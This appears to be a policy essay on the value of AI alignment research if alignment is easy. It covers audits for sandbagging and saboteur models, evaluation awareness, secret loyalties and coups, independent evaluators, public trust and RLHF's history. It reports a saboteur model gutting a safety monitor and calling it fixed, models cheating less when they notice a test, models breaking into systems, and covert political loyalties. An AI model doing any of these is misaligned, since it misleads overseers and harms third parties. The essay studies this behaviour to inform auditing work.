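False alarms matter most if alignment is easy, because every alarm about misalignment is then false. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included innocent models designed to look suspicious. In the first phase, the auditors missed a model that was hiding its abilities and flagged all three innocent ones.

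A model can raise suspicion without being designed as a decoy. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 50 answers from a model and had to describe its hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. When the answers came from a Llama model with no planted quirk, Sonnet correctly concluded that it had none only 8% of the time. It usually reported a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which could describe almost any chatbot. Giving the Llama model different instructions raised the figure to about half.

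If an audit passed half of all aligned models and 5% of misaligned ones, a pass would still be convincing, raising confidence that a model is aligned to 98.9%. But the audit would delay half of the aligned models. In the example with the 98% threshold, the average wait would be 3.5 months instead of 1.25, and the audit's value would fall from $475 million to $250 million.

People can remove many of these false alarms by checking the evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and included two models that were not saboteurs. In one conversation, a saboteur was supposed to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the monitor's lists of warning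 signs, so that the monitor could no longer detect anything, and reported the problem as fixed.

An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and identified all five models correctly. The agent's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging the scores hid it. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations that scored worst. Averaging a probe's scores over a very long input hid a short harmful request in much the same way.

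Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging, but an audit that misses half of all saboteurs would still do that one time in eight. To show with 95% confidence that an audit misses no more than one in 20, researchers would have to catch 59 in a row. The researcher was more than 97% sure about each saboteur, but could only put the chance that each innocent model was a saboteur below 50%. That was enough to win the game, but it fell far short of a 98% threshold. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the audit, because most of the models in the game were saboteurs, and the innocent ones misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do.

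### Good behaviour that depends on noticing a test

A model that recognises tests can make even a careful audit misleading. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a quick experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

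Peralice calls the work very tentative, and Fable 5.2 may have taken the sentence as a hint about how to behave. Still, an auditor who saw only the 7% figure would underestimate the cheating by a factor of five. The result also bears on whether alignment is easy, because an aligned model should behave the same whether or not it notices a test, as Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude.

Auditors can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested but didn't write this down. The company therefore looks for the awareness in the model's activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examines each conversation from the audit and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect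 the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

Cheema objects that this doesn't show how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is a good one, because awareness can make behaviour better or worse. When Mythos 5 broke into real systems, it had repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. A model that is careful with real people but reckless in what it believes is a simulation would look worse in an audit than in ordinary use, and its developer might withhold it for no good reason.

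A more informative method is to suppress the pattern of activations linked to noticing a test, run the same scenario again and compare the results. Anthropic tried this on an earlier model, and *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the findings. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it, while most other results changed little. Anthropic suggested that the model might behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or that checking whether a request is a test might be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would also do this with real criminals. A comparison with real attempts at misuse could help decide between these explanations.

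Measurements of a model's internals can also mislead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a probe for test awareness can respond to a prompt's format instead, and recommends combining several kinds of measurement. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. If alignment is easy, an aligned model would go uncertified in such a case only because it recognised the test. The evaluator could go ahead if researchers could show that the model behaved the same without this awareness.

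More realistic tests might do the same without interpretability. The UK's AI Security Institute collected real coding sessions in which its own staff used Claude, and checked whether models could tell these sessions from its test scenarios. If a model can't, its good behaviour in the tests is much better evidence of how it behaves in real use. But the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) concedes that this may not work for the most serious risks. Those arise in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet, so a model could guess from the job alone that it is being tested. For such jobs, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested may remain the best check, and this use of interpretability is the closest to what Anthropic had in mind for it in 2023.

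### Whom the model serves

So far, the audit has been a search for aims the developer didn't want. But easy alignment also helps owners with bad aims, because training then gives them what they ask for, including things they would never admit to asking for.

Lamerton and Roger study a case of this called a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances one person's or group's interests while appearing to work normally. Suppose a government buys an assistant that drafts good legal advice for every department, and for years nobody notices anything wrong. Then, during a disputed election, it starts giving slightly worse advice to officials who oppose the president.

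In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems' secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions are a key risk factor for AI-assisted coups. Someone who wants to seize power has usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems that secretly obey one person do more of the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people can refuse.

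Lamerton and Roger tested whether audits could catch such a loyalty. They trained small open models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that fitted those circumstances, and in at most 1% when a different politician replaced the favoured one. Auditors who could only talk to the models, and didn't know which politician the models favoured, found nothing. Telling the auditors about the circumstances didn't help. When they knew the politician's name, their best technique worked in at most 17% of attempts.

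Even with full knowledge, the auditors had trouble confirming the loyalty. An automated agent got the three main models to show the behaviour in 40–50% of attempts, but an ordinary version of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts. The models were small, and the loyalty was deliberately narrow, so a loyalty broad enough to support a coup might be easier to notice.

Checking the training data was more effective. An AI monitor that rated samples of the training conversations could pick out planted examples even when they were a small part of the data, although it became less precise as their share fell. A buyer who can only question the finished model should therefore not be much reassured if it passes. If the audit can't detect disloyal models, someone who was 99% confident that the model was loyal should still be 99% confident after it passes, and the remaining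 1% chance of disloyalty may be unacceptable for a system that helps run an army. Audits could add much more if they covered the training data and the model's internals, and confirmed that the model in use was the one the auditors had examined.

### The owner's control over the audit

One objection is that whoever controls the model also controls the audit. The owner can choose which version the auditors examine, leave out part of the training data, or end the visit when it becomes awkward. An owner with the auditors' tools could also keep adjusting the model until it passed. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access like its own employees have, including to its training processes, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that the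 company can revoke any authority an evaluator has over it, a power banks don't have over their regulators.

The objection is strongest when the person in charge has something to hide. If an employee or an outsider has tampered with the model, the owner wants the auditors to succeed and can give them whatever they need. An audit may make deception harder even for a dishonest chief executive, because more staff would have to take part in it or fail to notice it. Better auditing tools may make no difference when the owner is a government that nobody can compel to open its records.

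A funder can allow for this by estimating access and detection separately:

loyalties caught = attempts × share in which auditors get enough access × share they then detect

Suppose people try to plant 100 hidden loyalties. Auditors get enough access to check half of them and detect 40% of those, so they catch 20. Doubling the detection rate through research would catch another 20, and so would a law that secured access in every case. If auditors get access in only one case in ten, doubling the detection rate would catch just four more, and a funder might do better to work on access or to oppose concentrations of power in other ways.

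## Estimating the benefit for public trust

Even a thorough audit may not change what the public thinks. A hospital can be convinced that an AI assistant is safe, and some of its patients will still refuse to use it. If the assistant is in fact safe and useful, those patients lose something by refusing. Research that gave them good reason to change their minds would be worth the part of that loss it prevented.

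Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. A patient may take the wrong dose by trusting a bad assistant, or miss a warning about a drug interaction by distrusting a good one. More trust is therefore a benefit only when the system deserves it.

Suppose two companies each offer an assistant that helps with tax returns. The good assistant saves users $100 each on average, and the bad one costs them $300 each in fines. An advertising campaign about AI safety then wins each company 200 more users. The good assistant's new users gain $20,000 in total, while the bad one's new users lose $60,000. A safety label that only the good assistant could earn would bring the $20,000 gain without the $60,000 loss.

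Even if alignment is easy and no AI assistant has bad aims, some assistants may still make far more mistakes than others, so a campaign to increase trust in AI could lead people to trust unreliable ones. The campaign is also a bad hedge, because it would persuade people just as well if alignment were hard, when their trust could be dangerous. Work on trust counts as hedged research only if it makes people trust safe systems more than unsafe ones.

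### How worried people are

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll asked a question closer to alignment, and Our World in Data reports that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared this poll with four other surveys, and all five found more Americans negative than positive about AI.

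These answers don't measure distrust of a particular product. Someone can rely on a chatbot every day and still think the industry is moving too fast, perhaps because they worry about jobs. The Quinnipiac question is about future systems, so the answers to it are little help in estimating how many people avoid current ones.

If alignment is easy, fear of extinction from misaligned AI is mistaken but not unreasonable. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger takes the danger seriously, and the public has less evidence than he does. If people are worried because nobody has shown that the models are safe, the honest remedy is to produce the missing evidence. Reassuring them without it would make their opinions more accurate only by luck.

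Neither poll asked whether independent testing would change people's minds. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question in an older survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Three quarters said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that had safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, an independent ethics board and certification. That is encouraging, but few people would say that a safeguard made them trust something less, and the survey doesn't show whether they would notice the difference between a demanding audit and a superficial one.

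A rough estimate of the benefit needs four numbers:

benefit = people who refuse the product × share who refuse because they fear its aims × share whom good evidence would persuade × benefit per person

Suppose 10 million people would each gain $200 a year from an AI health assistant but won't use it. Three in ten fear what the model is trying to do, and the others worry about privacy or errors, or prefer a doctor. If good evidence persuaded a fifth of the first group to use it, 600,000 people would gain a total of $120 million a year. Crediting alignment research with the gains of all 10 million people would give $2 billion a year, nearly 17 times too much.

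The estimate should include only people who refuse a product they could have. If a hospital or developer holds the product back for lack of evidence, that loss is counted under verification and shouldn't be counted again here. The formula also omits political effects. Frightened voters may demand laws that restrict harmless systems, which could do far more harm than individual refusals, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much such laws would change if the evidence were better.

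### Low risk on weak evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how hard it is to produce that evidence. It covers the company's models up to July 15 and rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The company had rated it as very low in February, and thought the evidence could still support the February rating.

Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. A third is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment the company knows about. The company also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities or habits might change suddenly as they grow.

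METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

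METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

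A zoo doesn't need to know a newborn lion cub's temperament to be sure it won't kill a visitor, but it will need to know once the cub has grown. Similarly, confidence based on a model's limited abilities won't last as models become more capable. METR's agreement is a good reason to expect no catastrophe from the July models, but it gives the public little reason to trust what those models were trying to do.

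Even if all the July models were perfectly aligned, METR would probably have written much the same review, because the methods couldn't establish that they were. A company can therefore make a true claim of safety that nobody can confirm. People who hear that the evidence is "far from adequate" may reasonably trust the models less, and if alignment is easy, an honest review would have made their view of the models less accurate. This is the best argument that alignment research could improve public trust, since better methods would let the same reviewers reach a firmer conclusion about the same models.

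Some of the gap, though, could close without new science. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Fixing these problems with the survey doesn't require funding for interpretability research.

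METR's doubts about misalignment are harder to resolve. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and mainly doubted that the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. Making the assessment more sensitive means catching more misaligned models, which is the hard part of the auditing research described earlier.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

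Better access may help until better methods exist. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October 2026, with company equipment and access to internal tools. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

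Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders study the material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had attacked in July.

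Preparing evidence for an outsider can be useful even before the outsider reads it. When Anthropic first looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, it searched about 141,000 records of the model's work and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while collecting records to share with METR, staff found a batch the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, by then seven months old. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. So the public has a more complete account partly because Anthropic was preparing records for METR.

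METR's November work shows that an outside reviewer with deeper access may be unable to publish some of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR used extensive non-public data to re-examine Anthropic's argument about automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

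| METR's review | What METR could see | What Anthropic redacted from it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Nothing |
| How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The judgement the public got in November was better informed but harder to check. That difficulty mattered more because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently. Redaction may do less damage to reviews of alignment, because a competitor could learn a lot from exactly how Anthropic speeds up its research but would usually learn less from a record of Claude deleting a file it shouldn't have.

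Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, thinks talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). For example, companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so readers can form their own views and notice when a company has hired a friendly evaluator. She concedes that limited time and trade secrets will prevent full openness, and METR's report on the attack described its methods but didn't include its prompts.

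Readers have some reason to want to evaluate METR too. SE Gyges points out that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from those companies. METR discloses the social ties. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but this doesn't cover friendships. Six people are also a small team for a company with hundreds of millions of records.

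These objections weaken METR's reassurances more than its criticisms. A reviewer's friendliness is no reason to doubt its verdict that a report is "far from adequate", but its reassurances would be more convincing if an unrelated group could repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, makes the related point in the EconoTimes article that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

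### Making outside audits an obligation

A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it when relations worsen. The leaders of several AI companies went slightly beyond this kind of access on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord includes independent audits and protections against models accessing systems they shouldn't. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. At the meeting, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

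The accord isn't legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the accord reassures people before any auditor has checked anything, the extra trust is no better founded than trust won by advertising. The accord could still prove useful if the audits happen and the auditors publish their findings, or if the White House gives it legal force, which it was considering.

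In November 2026, Amodei went further and proposed that US law cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of development. A legal duty would partly answer the complaint that Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators at any time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports with approval that Amodei also argued for making federal law a minimum that states may exceed, and against letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits. Liability helps keep trust in line with the facts, because a company that passes a weak audit would still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

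Miles Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They compare AI with company accounts and food supplies, which outsiders check more rigorously, and argue that uncertainty about which AI systems deserve trust discourages people from using helpful systems and makes it easier to deploy dangerous ones. They propose four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. METR's October review of a single document would be near the bottom of such a scale.

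If alignment is easy, the main loss that alignment audits can reduce comes from people being discouraged from using AI. But a law can't require auditors to use methods that nobody has invented. Even with full access, an auditor using present tools would have trouble ruling out misalignment, so requiring audits might produce inconclusive verdicts every year. Legal duties to hold audits and research into alignment therefore depend on each other for much of their value.

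### Explanations that persuade too well

Some people hope that interpretability could build trust more directly by letting users see why a model gave its answer, though experiments with simpler AI systems give reasons for caution.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them recommendations, and some participants also saw explanations. The recommendations improved people's results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

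Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, a user follows 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user follows 76 right ones and 15 wrong ones. A company could truthfully advertise that trust has risen. But if following a wrong recommendation does twice as much harm as following a right one does good, the explanations have left the user worse off.

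Showing people a model's inner workings can also distract them. In experiments with 3,800 people in total, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*) asked participants to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Those who could see how the model calculated its prices didn't follow its predictions more closely than those who couldn't, and were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect the extra information overloaded them.

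Both teams tested ordinary users on single predictions. They did not test whether evidence about a large model's aims helps a trained auditor, who has weeks to check it and reason to look for faults. The results are therefore a stronger argument against putting a diagram of a model's activations on a product page than against giving the same activations to METR. Auditors can be misled too, but researchers can measure how often with auditing games.

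Researchers could test public reassurance the same way, by showing people audit summaries for good and bad models and recording how many would use each model. If the summaries raised trust in both equally, they would be reassuring people without helping them tell good models from bad ones. No such result is available for alignment audits, so any estimate of the share of worried people that good evidence would persuade, including the one in five used above, is a guess.

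### Safety research as marketing

Critics suspect that much safety research already works as advertising. A company that publishes alarming research about AI, along with its own careful precautions, looks both powerful and responsible. Amodei describes part of this effect when he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Anthropic also had reason to impress investors by October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public.

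Mowshowitz doubts that the recruits' answers are fully reliable. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic may praise a safety practice to fit in, and rival companies may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a broader case against the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Anthropic had told Congress that a configuration error best explained Claude's break-ins and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from this statement. It had also circulated a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin listed these alongside enormous spending on computing power and weakened promises to slow down if the company couldn't show that risks were under control.

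Amodei replied that the letter and the bill could have been handled better, but that Anthropic had often accepted commercial losses for the sake of safety. It had supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, run strict filters against biological weapons, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices lost the company money, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. Accepting a loss is evidence of sincerity only if a less sincere company would have avoided it. Strict weapons filters, for example, annoy some customers but also protect a company from lawsuits.

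Anthropic's admissions are harder to explain as marketing, because an ordinary advertisement would leave them out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through disclosures that include training on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and leaving agents unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. The company had also put a good deal of grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to graders. This makes the readable reasoning that reassures optimists less reliable.

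But readers can't judge a company's candour only from what it lets them see. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, five of them harsh, and the company blocks four of the harsh ones. The public would see six reviews, only one of them harsh. Anthropic deserves credit for not blocking METR's critical October review, but giving up the veto is more valuable because readers no longer have to wonder whether other reviews were blocked. Evaluators can also withhold criticism on their own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which followed a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims and asks for clearer disclosure standards.

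Safety research can be valuable even when a company has a commercial motive for it. Drug companies pay for trials because they want to sell drugs, and doctors still rely on the results when the rules make it hard to hide a failed trial. A useful test for safety research is whether the published evidence would have looked different if the model had been unsafe. The evidence on misalignment in Anthropic's July models did poorly on this test, whatever the company's motives. To the extent that safety attracts customers, recruits and investors, companies have their own reasons to pay for the research, so an outside funder's money adds less.

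## Subtracting what developers would do anyway

How much an outside funder's money adds depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a pothole outside a bakery does $100 of damage a week to passing cars, and a charity pays $500 to fill it. If the council would have left the hole for a year, the charity has prevented about $5,200 of damage. But if the baker was losing customers and would have filled it in two weeks, the charity has prevented only $200, less than it spent, even though the road looks the same in both cases.

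Research works similarly, except that nobody knows for certain whether someone else would have done it. A rough formula allows for this:

counterfactual value = yearly benefit × (q × d + (1 − q) × L)

Here q is the chance that someone else would have produced the result, d is how many years later they would have produced it, and L is how many years the result stays useful.

Suppose a method prevents $10 million of errors a year for ten years, for a total of $100 million. If there was a 90% chance that a company would have developed the method one year later, its counterfactual value is 10 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10), or $19 million. More than half of that comes from the 10% chance that nobody else would have done the work.

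### Why the most useful results lose the most

This subtraction is a serious problem for the claim that alignment research is worthwhile even if alignment is easy. The most convincing evidence that the research is useful is that companies save money by using it, but those companies had a reason to pay for it anyway. For example, a probe that cuts the cost of screening messages by $70 million a year is a good investment even for a company that has no interest in alignment. If no company would pay for a result, it may not be very useful.

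Outside funders can avoid paying for work developers would do anyway by looking for results that benefit society much more than they benefit any company. Suppose two projects cost $10 million each. One improves a coding assistant and brings $100 million of benefits, of which the developer keeps $60 million. The other is a test for hidden loyalties that brings $40 million of benefits, of which the developer keeps $2 million. The first project is more valuable, but the developer will pay for it anyway, so an outside funder adds more by choosing the second.

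### How RLHF became a product

RLHF is a good test case because researchers began it for safety reasons and companies later made a lot of money from it. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, full-time in 2017. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align an AI system relied on this kind of human feedback.

Christiano expected simple versions of training on human judgements to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good. But most researchers he talked to thought training on such expensive judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. He hoped getting the basic method to work would let researchers start on harder methods, such as debate.

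The first project, in 2017, was surprisingly successful. Christiano had considered starting with computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing. An attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to expand. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which completed its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

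OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and couldn't recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

### Whether RLHF sped up AI development

Some people who worried about AI safety thought this success had done harm, because it attracted money to a technology that nobody knew how to control. In a defence published in January 2023, Christiano argued that RLHF had not yet mattered much commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that as the method became more valuable, someone was more certain to develop it anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

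Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He also pointed out that the only other company focused on making AI more capable that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
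|---|---|---|
| How much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success | Little, because imitating good conversations would have worked about as well | At least half |

They mostly agreed about the amount of money. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was happy to accept that. But Habryka thought each dollar that ChatGPT attracted would do three to five times as much to hasten advanced AI as a dollar of ordinary AI investment, because more of the money would go directly towards building it.

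There was little evidence of how much RLHF itself contributed. Christiano had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on example answers and a successor trained with RLHF, and the differences were modest. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users in early 2023. Commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. Others replied that the cause might have been poor training data.

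Christiano's defence weakens the case for counting RLHF as a benefit of alignment research. If another method would have worked nearly as well, RLHF did little to speed up AI, but it also added little to the usefulness of chatbots. Habryka also recalled people who worked on RLHF telling him that it might well not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop it eventually, but that doing it early was still valuable because researchers could start sooner on whatever came next.

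Anthropic similarly argues that its work on Constitutional AI and debate would not have been possible without RLHF. This is a good reason to have developed RLHF early if alignment is hard, but a weaker one if alignment is easy, because RLHF and Constitutional AI are then already enough and a head start on more difficult methods is worth much less.

Alignment research is also criticized for speeding up AI, but that can become a benefit if alignment is easy. If advanced AI will bring benefits of $1 trillion a year, getting it a week sooner is worth about $19 billion, minus the harm from an extra week of misuse and disruption. Even Christiano's few days would be worth billions. If alignment is hard, the same few days are a loss, so speeding up AI fails as a hedge for the same reason that releasing models quickly does.

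### How much alignment the market will supply

Some optimists think companies will pay for all the alignment anyone needs. Nobody would buy a robot lawnmower that ran over cats, so a manufacturer has to fix that before it can sell any. The methods that make an AI system do what people want may also be much the same as those that let it understand what they want. If so, a company can't build a useful system without aligning it, and funders can spend their money on something else.

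Much of the evidence fits this argument. OpenAI built its own AI code reviewer, and Google and Anthropic built their own misuse probes. But the argument assumes that whoever pays for the model also suffers when it goes wrong, and can tell when that happens.

AI models often harm people who never chose to use them, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Suppose a filter costs a developer $5 million a year and prevents $50 million of harm to other people. If only $3 million of that harm would come back to the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, the developer loses money by installing the filter. A law that made developers pay for all the harm would give them a reason to install it, and might achieve more than a research grant.

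Rivals can also use the results. If a better alignment test costs $20 million to develop and would be worth $10 million to each of five companies, the five together would gain $30 million after paying for it. But none of them would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. This problem is smaller for work on one company's product, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting people, because the fix may not work on a rival's model. It is largest for theory, which anyone can use once it is published.

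Finally, a company may not want to know the answer to a safety question, or may not want others to know it. If its researchers discovered that a popular auditing method missed most saboteurs, publishing the result would cast doubt on the company's own safety claims, but keeping quiet would leave other companies relying on a bad test. A funder can't count on companies to publish embarrassing findings, though they sometimes do, as Anthropic did in its risk report.

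### Progress that comes with more capable models

A problem may go away as models improve, even when no company is trying to solve it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, and listed public relations and grant applications among the reasons people do it.

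The team first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into one capability score by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total on which the models differ most. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

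ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank first, second, third and fourth on capability, and the middle two swap places on safety. The sum of d² is 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
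|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages, a task used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
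| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers leave the problems these measure to future models and work on those that more computing power won't fix. Flattery and dangerous knowledge are good candidates, since both got worse as models became more capable.

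A high correlation suggests that an improvement would have come anyway, but doesn't prove it. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most alignment work, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability contributed nothing to safety. The team partly addressed this by testing base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The correlation for TruthfulQA was still about 70% in those models.

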